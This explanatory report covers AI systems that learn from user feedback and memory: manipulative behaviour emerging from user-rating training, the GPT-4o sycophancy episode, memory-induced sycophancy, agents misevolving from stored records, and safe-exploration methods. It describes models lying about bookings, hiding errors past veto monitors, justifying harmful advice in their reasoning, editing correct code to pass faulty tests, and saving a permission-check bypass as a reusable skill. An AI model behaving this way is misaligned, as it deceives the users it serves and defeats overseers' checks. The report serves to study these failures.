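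These tests contain no gullible gamblers, so nothing in them triggers the behaviour. But the behaviour extended beyond its training topics, as a model trained only in the action-advice setting also lied about bookings.

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from safety datasets. This did little in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' benchmark scores. A developer relying on the benchmarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

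Filtering worked somewhat better. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before each update. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that trained the model against the vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from inventing bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. Asking someone if they really want to visit New York in this weather sounds considerate, so it is harder to recognize as hiding an error. The veto model missed much of this even though it had the error message in its input and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

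The veto failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them after training only on borderline ones. Presumably the most encouraging of the borderline replies scored best, and training pushed the model further in that direction.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that an exhausted man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer. Still, a monitor that searched it for bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

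### Limits of the simulation

Williams and colleagues designed the users to be manipulable, so their results don't show how often a real product would learn to manipulate people. Their booking tool failed every time, and users in the action-advice setting enjoyed the harmful choice. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic, but they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge. They also think the targeting result makes realism less important, because the behaviour could emerge even if only a small minority of real users responded this way.

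GPT-4o-mini both provided the veto and judged most of the harm, so a failure to recognize some kinds of harm could have affected both. It didn't rate encouraging someone to overspend or overeat as harmful unless it was also told that the person was gullible. When the researchers left out the person's gullibility, they estimated that measured harm couldn't rise above about 85%.

The models were also small. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the same pattern at up to 27 billion parameters, still far fewer than a leading chatbot has. As evidence from real people, the paper cites a lower-stakes 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which the same mechanism led models trained on human ratings to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

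### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe any experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody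 outside OpenAI can tell how much.

The update generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Managers had to weigh the test results against these concerns, and they released the update.

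Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety. A version called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

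The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled a fairly precise warning.

OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had not gone wrong.

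Complaints began almost immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about a day later. But the previous version, which dated from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

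OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, training and testing each as a batch rather than continuously, and people approved every release. The April episode is therefore evidence about user approval as a reward signal and as a test, but only indirect evidence about fast update loops such as Cursor's. It still weakens the idea that human sign-off makes a loop safe. OpenAI's staff had time to object, and some did, but the decision-makers relied on much the same metrics that the training had been raising.

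OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let volunteers try some versions early.

### What do users' ratings reward?

The GPT-4o complaints show that people don't always enjoy flattery. Users in the A/B tests liked HH, the flattering version, but the most vocal users hated it. The two groups may have been different sorts of people, or flattery may become irritating only with repetition or once others start making fun of it.

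Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this more carefully. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers set up a sycophantic version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and another version to endorse them less often. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

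The version that made people less conciliatory also got better ratings, but it is less certain that it made them worse off. A companion experiment with 804 people used written scenarios in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the conflicts that people brought to the live chats, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The live-chat experiment also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they later did.

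*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user lets the AI make moral judgements or decisions that depend on the user's own values. Examples include confirming that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, declaring somebody's partner a narcissist, and scripting a series of romantic messages that the user seems to send word for word.

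Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average for all three types.

This is the closest evidence to what an update loop would receive, though it has weaknesses. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Somebody in distress might be grateful for any sympathetic answer, so the topic could explain part of the difference. The researchers also mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what happened to people afterwards. An update based on these ratings would still reinforce the conversations that got more thumbs-ups, whatever the reason.

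### Would better feedback solve the problem?

One proposal is to wait and see whether users stay satisfied. OpenAI's first account of the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but the announcement gives no results.

Collecting ratings later would help with some failures. The couple with the imaginary reservation will change their rating when they get to the restaurant. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached. In many of these cases, the person regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me", and a rating collected the next day would reflect that regret. But they also found about 50 cases in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and often acted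 on them. Most of these people still believed them, so asking again later would produce another thumbs-up. Someone the model had talked out of a booking might also never learn that the booking system was down.

What a company measures while it waits also matters. HH won on daily return as well as immediate preference, so counting return visits would have favoured it even more. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes frequent use a doubtful measure of benefit, even though unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more. Training on a reward that counts later behaviour can also favour answers that change people, as it did for the long-horizon recommenders in Carroll's earlier simulations. Williams and colleagues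 saw no significant increase in harm when they tried conversations of up to ten steps instead of one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak reassurance.

Another proposal is to mix approval with a signal that reflects expert judgement. OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have worked this way until the April update weakened its influence, which suggests that the balance between the signals matters a lot. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 with experts and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is the expert score plus w times the user score, the honest answer gets the higher reward as long as w is below 0.5. If a user who badly wants reassurance gives the honest answer only 0.1 and the flattering one still 0.9, w must be below 0.25. With w at 0.4, training would therefore favour honesty for most people but flattery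 for the person who most needs honesty. The same kind of targeting appeared in the simulated therapy setting.

Expert feedback also has to detect the problem, and current substitutes for experts often fail to. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained in the Anthropic style to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and on a set of artificial prompts it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. GPT-4o-mini had similar trouble when used as a veto. When GPT-4o was rolled back, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and that a full one would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

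In the one well-documented case, human experts on OpenAI's tone team noticed what the tests had missed, but they had no power to stop the release. Later that year, OpenAI put more weight on safety for vulnerable users. In August it released GPT-5, which validated people less. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. GPT-5 was a new model, so we can't tell from their comparison which change made the difference.

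Some users found GPT-5 cold. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. The message they describe linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

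## Does memory count as learning if the weights stay fixed?

An assistant can adapt to a user without any training. If a user mentions being vegetarian and the assistant suggests a lentil curry a month later, the model's weights may not have changed in between. Software around the model saved a note during the first conversation and added it to the model's input in the second. Cursor and Meta change their models' weights in response to what users do, whereas a memory system changes only the text the model reads.

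### From conversation to stored note

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the process as two steps:

M = Extract(D)

y = G(q, Retrieve(q, M))

D is the record of past conversations, M the collection of stored memories, q a new request and y the answer. G is the language model, which stays the same throughout. Retrieval usually means searching for memories related to the request, though some products skip the search. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the leading chat assistants usually add a fixed set of memories to every new conversation.

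The stored text can take several forms. A user profile holds facts and preferences about one person, such as "vegetarian" or "likes short emails". A log of past attempts records what an agent did and how it turned out, so the agent can look up similar cases. An agent can also write instructions for itself, such as "run the tests before changing anything", and follow them in later tasks that are nothing like the original.

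Claude's memory feature keeps a user profile. Anthropic announced the current version on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended, but it now adds topics while the user is chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If someone mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts with the new date. The chat assistant shares this memory with Cowork, a desktop agent for longer jobs. Users can read the entries topic by topic, edit or delete them, and pause or reset the feature. Unless they change a setting, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs.

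### What if the user changes?

Kenton and colleagues test for adaptation by checking whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose an assistant sends a user a news briefing every morning. From January to March, she finishes 90% of the short briefings and 40% of the long ones. In April she starts commuting by train, and the two percentages swap.

If her profile lists "prefers short briefings" and nothing updates it, the assistant will still send short briefings in May, so it fails the test even though it has a memory.

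Now suppose the assistant records every briefing it sends but not whether she finishes it. By April it has about ninety entries, nearly all of them for short briefings. Nothing in them shows that her habits have changed, and a model that tends to imitate earlier examples may send short briefings even more consistently.

A third version records both the length and whether she finished, and sends the less successful length one day in ten. In April it sends about 27 short briefings, which she finishes 40% of the time, and three long ones, which she finishes 90% of the time. A capable model that reads these records can switch to long briefings with no change to its weights. But it has to rely on the April records, because over all four months she still finished a higher share of the short briefings (about 78%) than of the long ones (about 53%).

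A system with memory learns from its effects only if it saves the results and later uses them. If the user asks for longer briefings, a memory feature like Claude's could save the request, but this works only for changes that she notices and mentions. A log of what she finishes can pick up changes she never mentions, but it will also favour whatever keeps her reading.

### Reward hacking without training

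Feedback can distort a model's output within a single task, before anything reaches long-term memory. Suppose a script shows a frozen model the click rate of its last headline and asks for a better one. The model might start with "What the new budget does to your bus fare", then write "Your bus fare is about to change", and then "Your bus pass may soon be worthless". Clicks rise with each revision while accuracy falls. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the model adapts to the score through its input text.

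*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested for reward hacking in essay revision. A language model repeatedly revised an essay using feedback from a language-model judge, and the researchers compared the judge's scores with human ones. With GPT-3.5, the scores diverged. The researchers also used a judge outside the loop to separate the effect of revision from that of using a model as judge, and concluded that repeated revision was critical to the divergence. Reward hacking was more likely when the writer and judge saw the same history, and sharing the history mattered more than its length.

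GPT-4 had the problem to a lesser extent, which suggested that it might fade in stronger models. But *COBALT* (2026) found a considerable amount of in-context reward hacking in much newer models. Some tests in its coding tasks were wrong, so a correct program could fail them. The models could edit only their own code, and they sometimes changed correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on tasks with faulty tests helped only partly. The paper calls the influence of such feedback "in-context optimization pressure", a term from Pan and colleagues (2024).

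If the system saves nothing, the distortion ends with the task, but if it saves the lesson "alarming headlines do well", tomorrow's first headline may be as distorted as today's last. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, illustrate the difference with two coding agents that both bypass a permission check. One does something unsafe once and keeps no record. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and reuses the skill in later work.

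### Does a stored profile make an assistant more agreeable?

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

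With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

For the three models that profiles affected, using the students' full conversations instead had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with each profile may have mattered more than the information in it. Longer input may also have contributed, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised Gemini's rate by 9 points. The researchers built the profiles themselves because they couldn't test commercial memory features directly.

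In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested commercial memory systems, and they think the main problem is extraction. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception or a dubious moral rule. They then asked the model a related multiple-choice question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three memory systems had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

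| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Extraction can store the user's claim without the assistant's reply. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains why they don't, the stored note may contain only the user's belief. In a further test, the simulated assistant either supported the user's view or argued against it. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same either way (43.7% and 42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake after the assistant objected.

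Labelling the original conversation as a set of memories also raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%, even though extraction had removed nothing.

Developers can fix some of this. Replacing Mem0's notes with a prose summary of what both sides said reduced the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved results on a separate test of recall. However, the test conversations had at most four turns per speaker, and Bensal and colleagues expect their summaries to work less well as contradictory claims build up over a longer history.

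Keeping the whole conversation can also reduce accuracy. On Xiang and colleagues' factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 49% of the time without memory and 31% with the whole conversation.

Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of about 97% across 18 models on their sycophancy tests. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that would provoke failures, and they counted a model as failing a test if any of its three answers was bad. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, whose failure rates ranged from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 100% for three others, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter the problem.

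They also tested stricter retrieval, passing on only the memories that closely matched the request. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, largely because the assistant had almost stopped using its memory. Failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

A company that measures only how well its memory feature recalls things could miss this trade-off. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's memory. From 2025 to 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT can tell when to ignore a preference.

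### Agents that learn from their own records

Some agents learn from notes about their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, which writes down general strategies after attempting programming tasks, using Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. After three rounds of ordinary software problems, the researchers put the strategies into the model's input and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any strategies to 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. About a quarter of requests made with the strategies ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

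The weights were the same before and after, so the added text must account for nearly all of the difference. It isn't clear which feature of the text was responsible, because the comparison was with no memory. A long passage of unrelated technical advice might also have made the model refuse less often.

A second experiment used the memory design of another system, AgentNet, which saves past attempts and their outcomes. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history of actions and feedback, then a new request for which the previously successful approach was a bad choice. In one, a medical assistant offered reassurance and breathing exercises to somebody who had been shot. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose the previously successful approach, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of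 cases. With no history, none of the seven models tested did so. The histories were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often such misleading records arise in practice.

The researchers also let a customer-service agent build its own record over 100 rounds of simulated conversations, giving it ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its results suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues trained models on the models' own data, the models became less safe gradually. Ten requests in one scenario are too few to show that memory usually fails suddenly, but a single entry can have a large effect as soon as an agent retrieves it.

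Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised SE-Agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the AgentNet cases, it lowered the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Is memory safer than changing the weights?

| | Memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One user for a personal profile; everyone an agent serves if they share its log | Usually everyone who receives the new version |
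| Speed | As soon as the next request | Hours to weeks in the language-model loops described earlier |
| Readability | Ordinary text, with effects that can be hard to predict | Billions of numbers |
| Reversibility | Delete the entry and anything derived from it | Restore an earlier checkpoint and lose later improvements too |
| What a test of the base model still establishes | How the same weights behave without the stored text | How an earlier set of weights behaved |

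One advantage of memories is that people can read and delete them. If a service agent starts giving refunds to everyone, an engineer can remove a suspicious memory, repeat the same request and see whether the behaviour stops. To do the same with one example from Composer's training data, Cursor would have to retrain the model without it.

But reading a memory doesn't necessarily reveal how it will affect the system's answers. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which memories would turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and most performed poorly. A person might do better, but often the only person who can check a personal profile is the user. A user who believes that antibiotics cure colds will find nothing to correct in a note recording that belief.

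The user may not see every memory, either. ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't necessarily include them all, according to a reply in the forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* that cites OpenAI's documentation.

Deleting a memory can also take several steps. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that ChatGPT can use details people have asked it to save and information from their past chats. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a piece of information completely, a user has to check the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

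Gong and colleagues add that deleting a source may not remove its effects from what the system has since built on it. For example, if a coding agent has turned one unsafe workaround into a general skill, deleting the record of the first incident leaves the skill in place.

A test of the base model remains valid for those weights. If someone repeats Shao and colleagues' test without the stored strategies, the model should still refuse nearly every harmful request. But that refusal rate does not apply to the agent with its strategies. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar concern about tools and elaborate prompts, which outside companies can add to a finished model in more ways than its developer can anticipate.

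If the weights stay fixed, a developer can give the model thousands of sample profiles and logs before release, including misleading ones, and see how it responds. If the weights keep changing, the developer can't test next month's version in advance because it doesn't exist yet. Even with fixed weights, sample memories can't cover everything that real users and agents will write, so the developer would also have to test the model with memories that had built up during use.

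A stored memory can also influence the weights later. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. If OpenAI trained a model on a saved memory, deleting the memory afterwards wouldn't undo the training.

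## Can a system explore on real users safely?

A developer can test a model on sample memories or replay old clicks before a release, but neither shows how people will react to something new. To learn that, the developer has to show a new headline to real readers, and if the headline is misleading, it will mislead some of them before the developer finds out.

Research on safe exploration tries to limit this damage. "Safe" usually means that performance stays above a chosen level with high probability. How well this protects users depends on whose experience is measured and over what period. A bound on total loss lets a site do badly on some visits as long as its total performance so far stays high enough. A bound at every step requires each option the site tries to be good enough on its own. A bound for each person would protect individuals even when everyone else benefits, but it is the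 hardest to provide because one person supplies so little data.

### Exploring on a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The current page is the baseline, with an average reward of μ<sub>0</sub>. After every visit t, the options shown so far must satisfy

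μ(a<sub>1</sub>) + μ(a<sub>2</sub>) + … + μ(a<sub>t</sub>) ≥ (1 − α) × μ<sub>0</sub> × t

where μ(a) is an option's average reward and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the company is prepared to lose.

Suppose the baseline gets 0.10 clicks per visit and α is 0.1, so the running average must never fall below 0.09. An untried option might get no clicks. Each baseline visit gets 0.01 clicks more than the minimum, and each visit spent on the new option could fall 0.09 short, so the system needs nine baseline visits for each experiment. It can use the new option for at most 100 of the first 1,000 visits, because it needs the other 900 to get the required 90 clicks. It can use the new option more often as results rule out the lowest click rates.

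| Lowest plausible click rate of the new option | Most visits it can have in the first 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 8% | 500 |
| 9% or more | 1,000 |

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts with the option that ordinary UCB would choose. It calculates what the budget would be after showing that option, using the lowest plausible reward for everything it has tried. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the algorithm shows that option; otherwise, it shows the baseline.

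The company chooses δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the total stays high enough after every visit, however long the system runs. This caution adds regret roughly in proportion to 1/(αμ<sub>0</sub>), so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the added regret. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed and that individual results vary independently around it. The company doesn't need to know the baseline's reward in advance, because a second version of the algorithm learns it.

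Ordinary UCB offers no such protection. In experiments from *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), it explored heavily at the start and could break the limit by a wide margin. The paper also tests an algorithm that must meet the limit only at certain checkpoints. The algorithm's budget sometimes fell below zero between them.

The requirement applies to expected clicks, so the actual number can still fall lower by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system actually receives, but it assumes that the baseline gives the same known reward every time, which isn't true of any headline.

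A running total also lets a system offset later losses with earlier gains. If a better page earns 0.12 clicks a visit for a million visits, the site has 120,000 clicks, enough to meet the requirement for 1,333,333 visits. It could then show a page that gets no clicks for the next 333,333 visits. Conservative UCB is unlikely to do this, but its guarantee allows it.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the user. As in LinUCB, the expected reward is a weighted sum of features, but all the options share one set of unknown weights, so trying one option also gives information about similar ones. The algorithm tracks every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well. It finds the option that looks best under the most favourable weights, then checks whether the total reward would still be high enough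 under the least favourable ones. If not, it follows the company's existing policy.

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 options, with the tenth best as the baseline. Over 1,000 runs, the ordinary algorithm broke the limit in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the limit was tight, and the conservative one never did. The conservative algorithm uses the baseline only a limited number of times, so the extra regret eventually stops growing. But the simulated rewards were weighted sums with fixed weights, as the proof assumes, and they didn't test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

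### Requiring every option to be good enough

For settings that lie on a scale, such as the number of notifications an app sends each day, a developer can use SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), SafeOpt needs a minimum acceptable result, at least one setting already known to be safe, and a limit (called a Lipschitz constant) on how quickly results can change between settings.

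Suppose users rate the app out of ten and the developer will not accept an average below 6. Two notifications a day score at least 7, and each extra one can change the score by at most 0.5. Four notifications must then score at least 6, so the app can try them. If the results show that four score at least 6.6, five must score at least 6.1 and are also safe to try. If five score at least 6.2, six could score as low as 5.7, so the app does not try six.

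SafeOpt tries only the safe settings that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe. A version for robotics in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) picks whichever of these has the most uncertain outcome. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) proves a guarantee typical of such methods, that with probability at least 1 − δ, everything the algorithm tries meets the safety constraints.

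Starting from a safe setting can also trap the algorithm. If six notifications would score 5.8 but ten would score 7.5, it will never reach ten. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) identifies this as a cost of letting the algorithm start from a safe set of any size, and says the method also requires knowing the Lipschitz constant. With a wrong value, the app's first experiment could take users from 7 down to 3 if one extra notification could lower the score by 2 points. Some popular variants drop the constant and rely on a statistical model's error ranges, which are only as good as the model.

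This method suits text poorly because a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. "Take the second dose" and "skip the second dose" differ by one word, so evidence that one is safe is no help in judging the other.

### Checking a policy before anyone sees it

A developer can hold back a whole policy until old data show that it is probably good enough, instead of controlling each experiment. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy performing below a chosen level is at most δ.

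Their algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. The test weights old records by the probabilities of the logged choices, much as the Decision Service did, and calculates a level that the candidate's performance probably exceeds. If that level is high enough, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place.

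The split matters because every extra test is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. If a developer tests two candidate policies on the same data, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, the chance of passing at least one bad policy can reach 10%.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to do the calculation. The most cautious makes no assumption about how results are distributed. In a demonstration that allowed a 5% error rate, it made no errors in 100,000 trials, which suggests that it requires more data than necessary. The other two are standard statistical methods that need less data but can exceed the allowed error rate.

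A company that keeps updating its policy has to repeat the test for each update. The paper originally understated the resulting risk, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the figure. The probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most kδ. With δ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and so no longer limits the risk, though the true risk may be lower.

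A stricter δ can restore the guarantee. To keep the total risk at 5% over a year of daily updates, δ has to be about 0.014%, and each update then needs about 2.6 times as much data, by the formula for the most cautious test. On MSN's schedule of one release every five minutes, each update would need about 4.1 times as much, but the system would collect only five minutes of new data between releases.

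A test can measure harm as well as performance. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes algorithms that let the user define a harm separately from the reward and that limit the probability that an update makes it worse. One example, tested on a detailed simulation of human metabolism, is a policy for calculating how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The paper's algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. Because the policy is for one person, this example also comes close to bounding the risk to an individual.

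Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent harm that the person using it never thought of. It also needs data on the harm and on the choices that the new policy would make.

### A trial of online learning in dental care

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a trial in which an algorithm explored cautiously on real patients. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 people at risk of dental disease used an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm used Thompson sampling to decide whether to send each of them a message encouraging them to brush. About once a week, it updated one shared model using everyone's data.

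The algorithm controlled only whether to send a message, so a bad decision meant an unwanted message or a missed reminder. The probability of sending one had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8, so over 140 decisions a person could expect between 28 and 112 messages, whatever the algorithm had learned. These limits kept enough randomness in the data for later analysis, but someone who got no benefit from the messages would still receive one for at least a fifth of the decisions, on average.

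The reward was brushing quality minus a penalty when frequent messages were likely to make someone less responsive later. The designers had to estimate this penalty because the algorithm learned only from immediate results. They also monitored the system during the trial and prepared fallback methods in case part of it failed.

The system ran for the whole trial, although an engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants. This is evidence that a small team can run an online learner on patients under close supervision. The trial couldn't establish whether learning improved participants' brushing or their teeth, because every participant used the learning version. The team planned a randomized controlled trial next.

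### Do the guarantees hold in a live product?

All the guarantees depend on what the reward or the chosen safety measure records. The headline "Your bus pass may soon be worthless" misleads readers but has a 9% click rate. If the baseline is the accurate bus-fare headline at 6% and α is 0.1, the site needs 5.4 clicks per 100 views. The misleading headline adds 3.6 clicks to the budget for every 100 views, six times as many as the accurate one, so by this measure it is the safest headline the site could show. A separate limit on complaints or corrections might catch the problem, but only if readers find out that the headline misled them.

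Late effects are another difficulty. Suppose the site has 10,000 visits an hour and sends 10% of them to a new design that drives people away after 30 days. The new design will have received 720,000 visits before the first evidence of harm arrives, and returning to the baseline design won't by itself bring back the readers who left. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have later effects, following the baseline policy may not immediately rebuild the safety budget.

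People also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the future doesn't resemble the past. Wu and colleagues adapt their method to options whose rewards change unpredictably, but they still assume the baseline's reward stays fixed. If interest in the whole site falls and the baseline's click rate drops from 10% to 8%, even showing the baseline to everyone will eventually break a 9% requirement.

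People's responses to a system can change within weeks. In *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied HeartSteps, an app that encouraged people to walk, by sending suggestions at random over six weeks. At first, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 66%, but the effect faded as the study went on. A system that relied on the early results would have kept interrupting people for very little benefit.

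If the system changes its users, the comparison with the baseline is hard to interpret. The site might estimate that the baseline would get 6% today, but today's readers have spent months with the new policy, and the site has no record of how they would have responded without it.

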